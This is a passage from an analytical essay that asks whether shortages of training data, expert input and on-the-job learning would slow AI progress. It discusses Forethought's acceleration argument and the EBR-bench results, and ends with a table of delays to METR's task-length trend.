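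Forethought replies that both problems slow every step by about the same proportion. In its example, one stage of progress would take four months and the next would take one. If each takes 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the total time.

Forethought's conclusion depends on whether the handicap stays constant. In this example, the acceleration would disappear only if the second stage took six times as long as it would without data limits, instead of 1.5 times. That is a large increase, so the conclusion is fairly safe if progress would otherwise speed up this sharply. But if the stages would take four months and then three without data limits, a handicap that grew from 50% to 100% would make both last six months, removing the acceleration. The handicap could plausibly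 grow this way, since the first new techniques will probably resemble ones people have described and later ones may not.

It is also unclear how much past progress came from better methods. Forethought concedes that a large part of the measured gain in efficiency may have come from better data. Patel and Han's experiment with small models supports this, since better data improved the models much more than better design did. If most of the improvement in data came from human experts and human-built software, a forecast that extends the trend past human level includes a source of progress that will have run low by then.

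One reader of Forethought's essay also objected that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so a model may need to learn from as few examples as a person does before it can drive research by itself. If so, the acceleration can't begin until someone has solved the data problem. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers before then, because it can make up for needing more examples with speed, knowledge and many parallel copies. It adds that thousands of copies could eventually master a new technique faster than people, who also start with no experience of it.

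### Learning on the job

An agent that learned from its own experience, as people do for most of their working skills, could make up for much of the missing data. It would not need a record of how someone else handled a company's accounts, because it could learn from the mistakes it made in its first month of handling them.

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test for this ability. Models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly, which gives them a chance to improve by learning from earlier games. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported little evidence of such learning.

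This is a single game, and newer models may do better. *Biology-in-the-loop*, by contrast, found that models learned from experimental results they saw during a project. One possible reason is that those results showed which choices had worked, whereas an agent that loses a game can't tell from the loss which of its many decisions caused it. Long projects are usually more like the game. EBR-bench is therefore evidence that agents can't yet use their own experience to replace missing records of long work, at least when feedback arrives late.

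The result is weaker evidence about training. Reinforcement learning can improve a model even if the agent learns nothing from one attempt to the next, and that is how models have improved at long coding tasks so far. But reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than a person would need.

### How much a shortage would slow long tasks

A shortage of web text alone would probably do little for a year or two to slow progress on software tasks with clear goals. GPT-5 could complete longer tasks than o3, even though Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model. Agents also produce new logs of long tasks every day. The cost of practice seems a more likely obstacle than a lack of text.

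Work that depends on judgement is more exposed to a shortage of training data. Its data come from experts, recordings and users' corrections, and a laboratory that lost all of these would have few checks to replace them with. Progress on this work would probably slow more than progress on broad benchmarks, many of which have answers that software can grade.

The table shows how different slowdowns would affect METR's trend, starting from tasks of one working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach month-long tasks in about seven months and year-long tasks in about 20 months.

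| Cut in growth rate | Delay in reaching month-long tasks | Delay in reaching year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 1 month | 2 months |
| 30% | 3 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 20 months |

For software, the first row looks closest if only web text runs out. For research that relies on judgement, the last row is possible if expert help runs out too, and the starting point is also much lower than a week. Such a delay would also postpone any acceleration from automated research, and therefore some of the later progress in hacking, biology and general capability.
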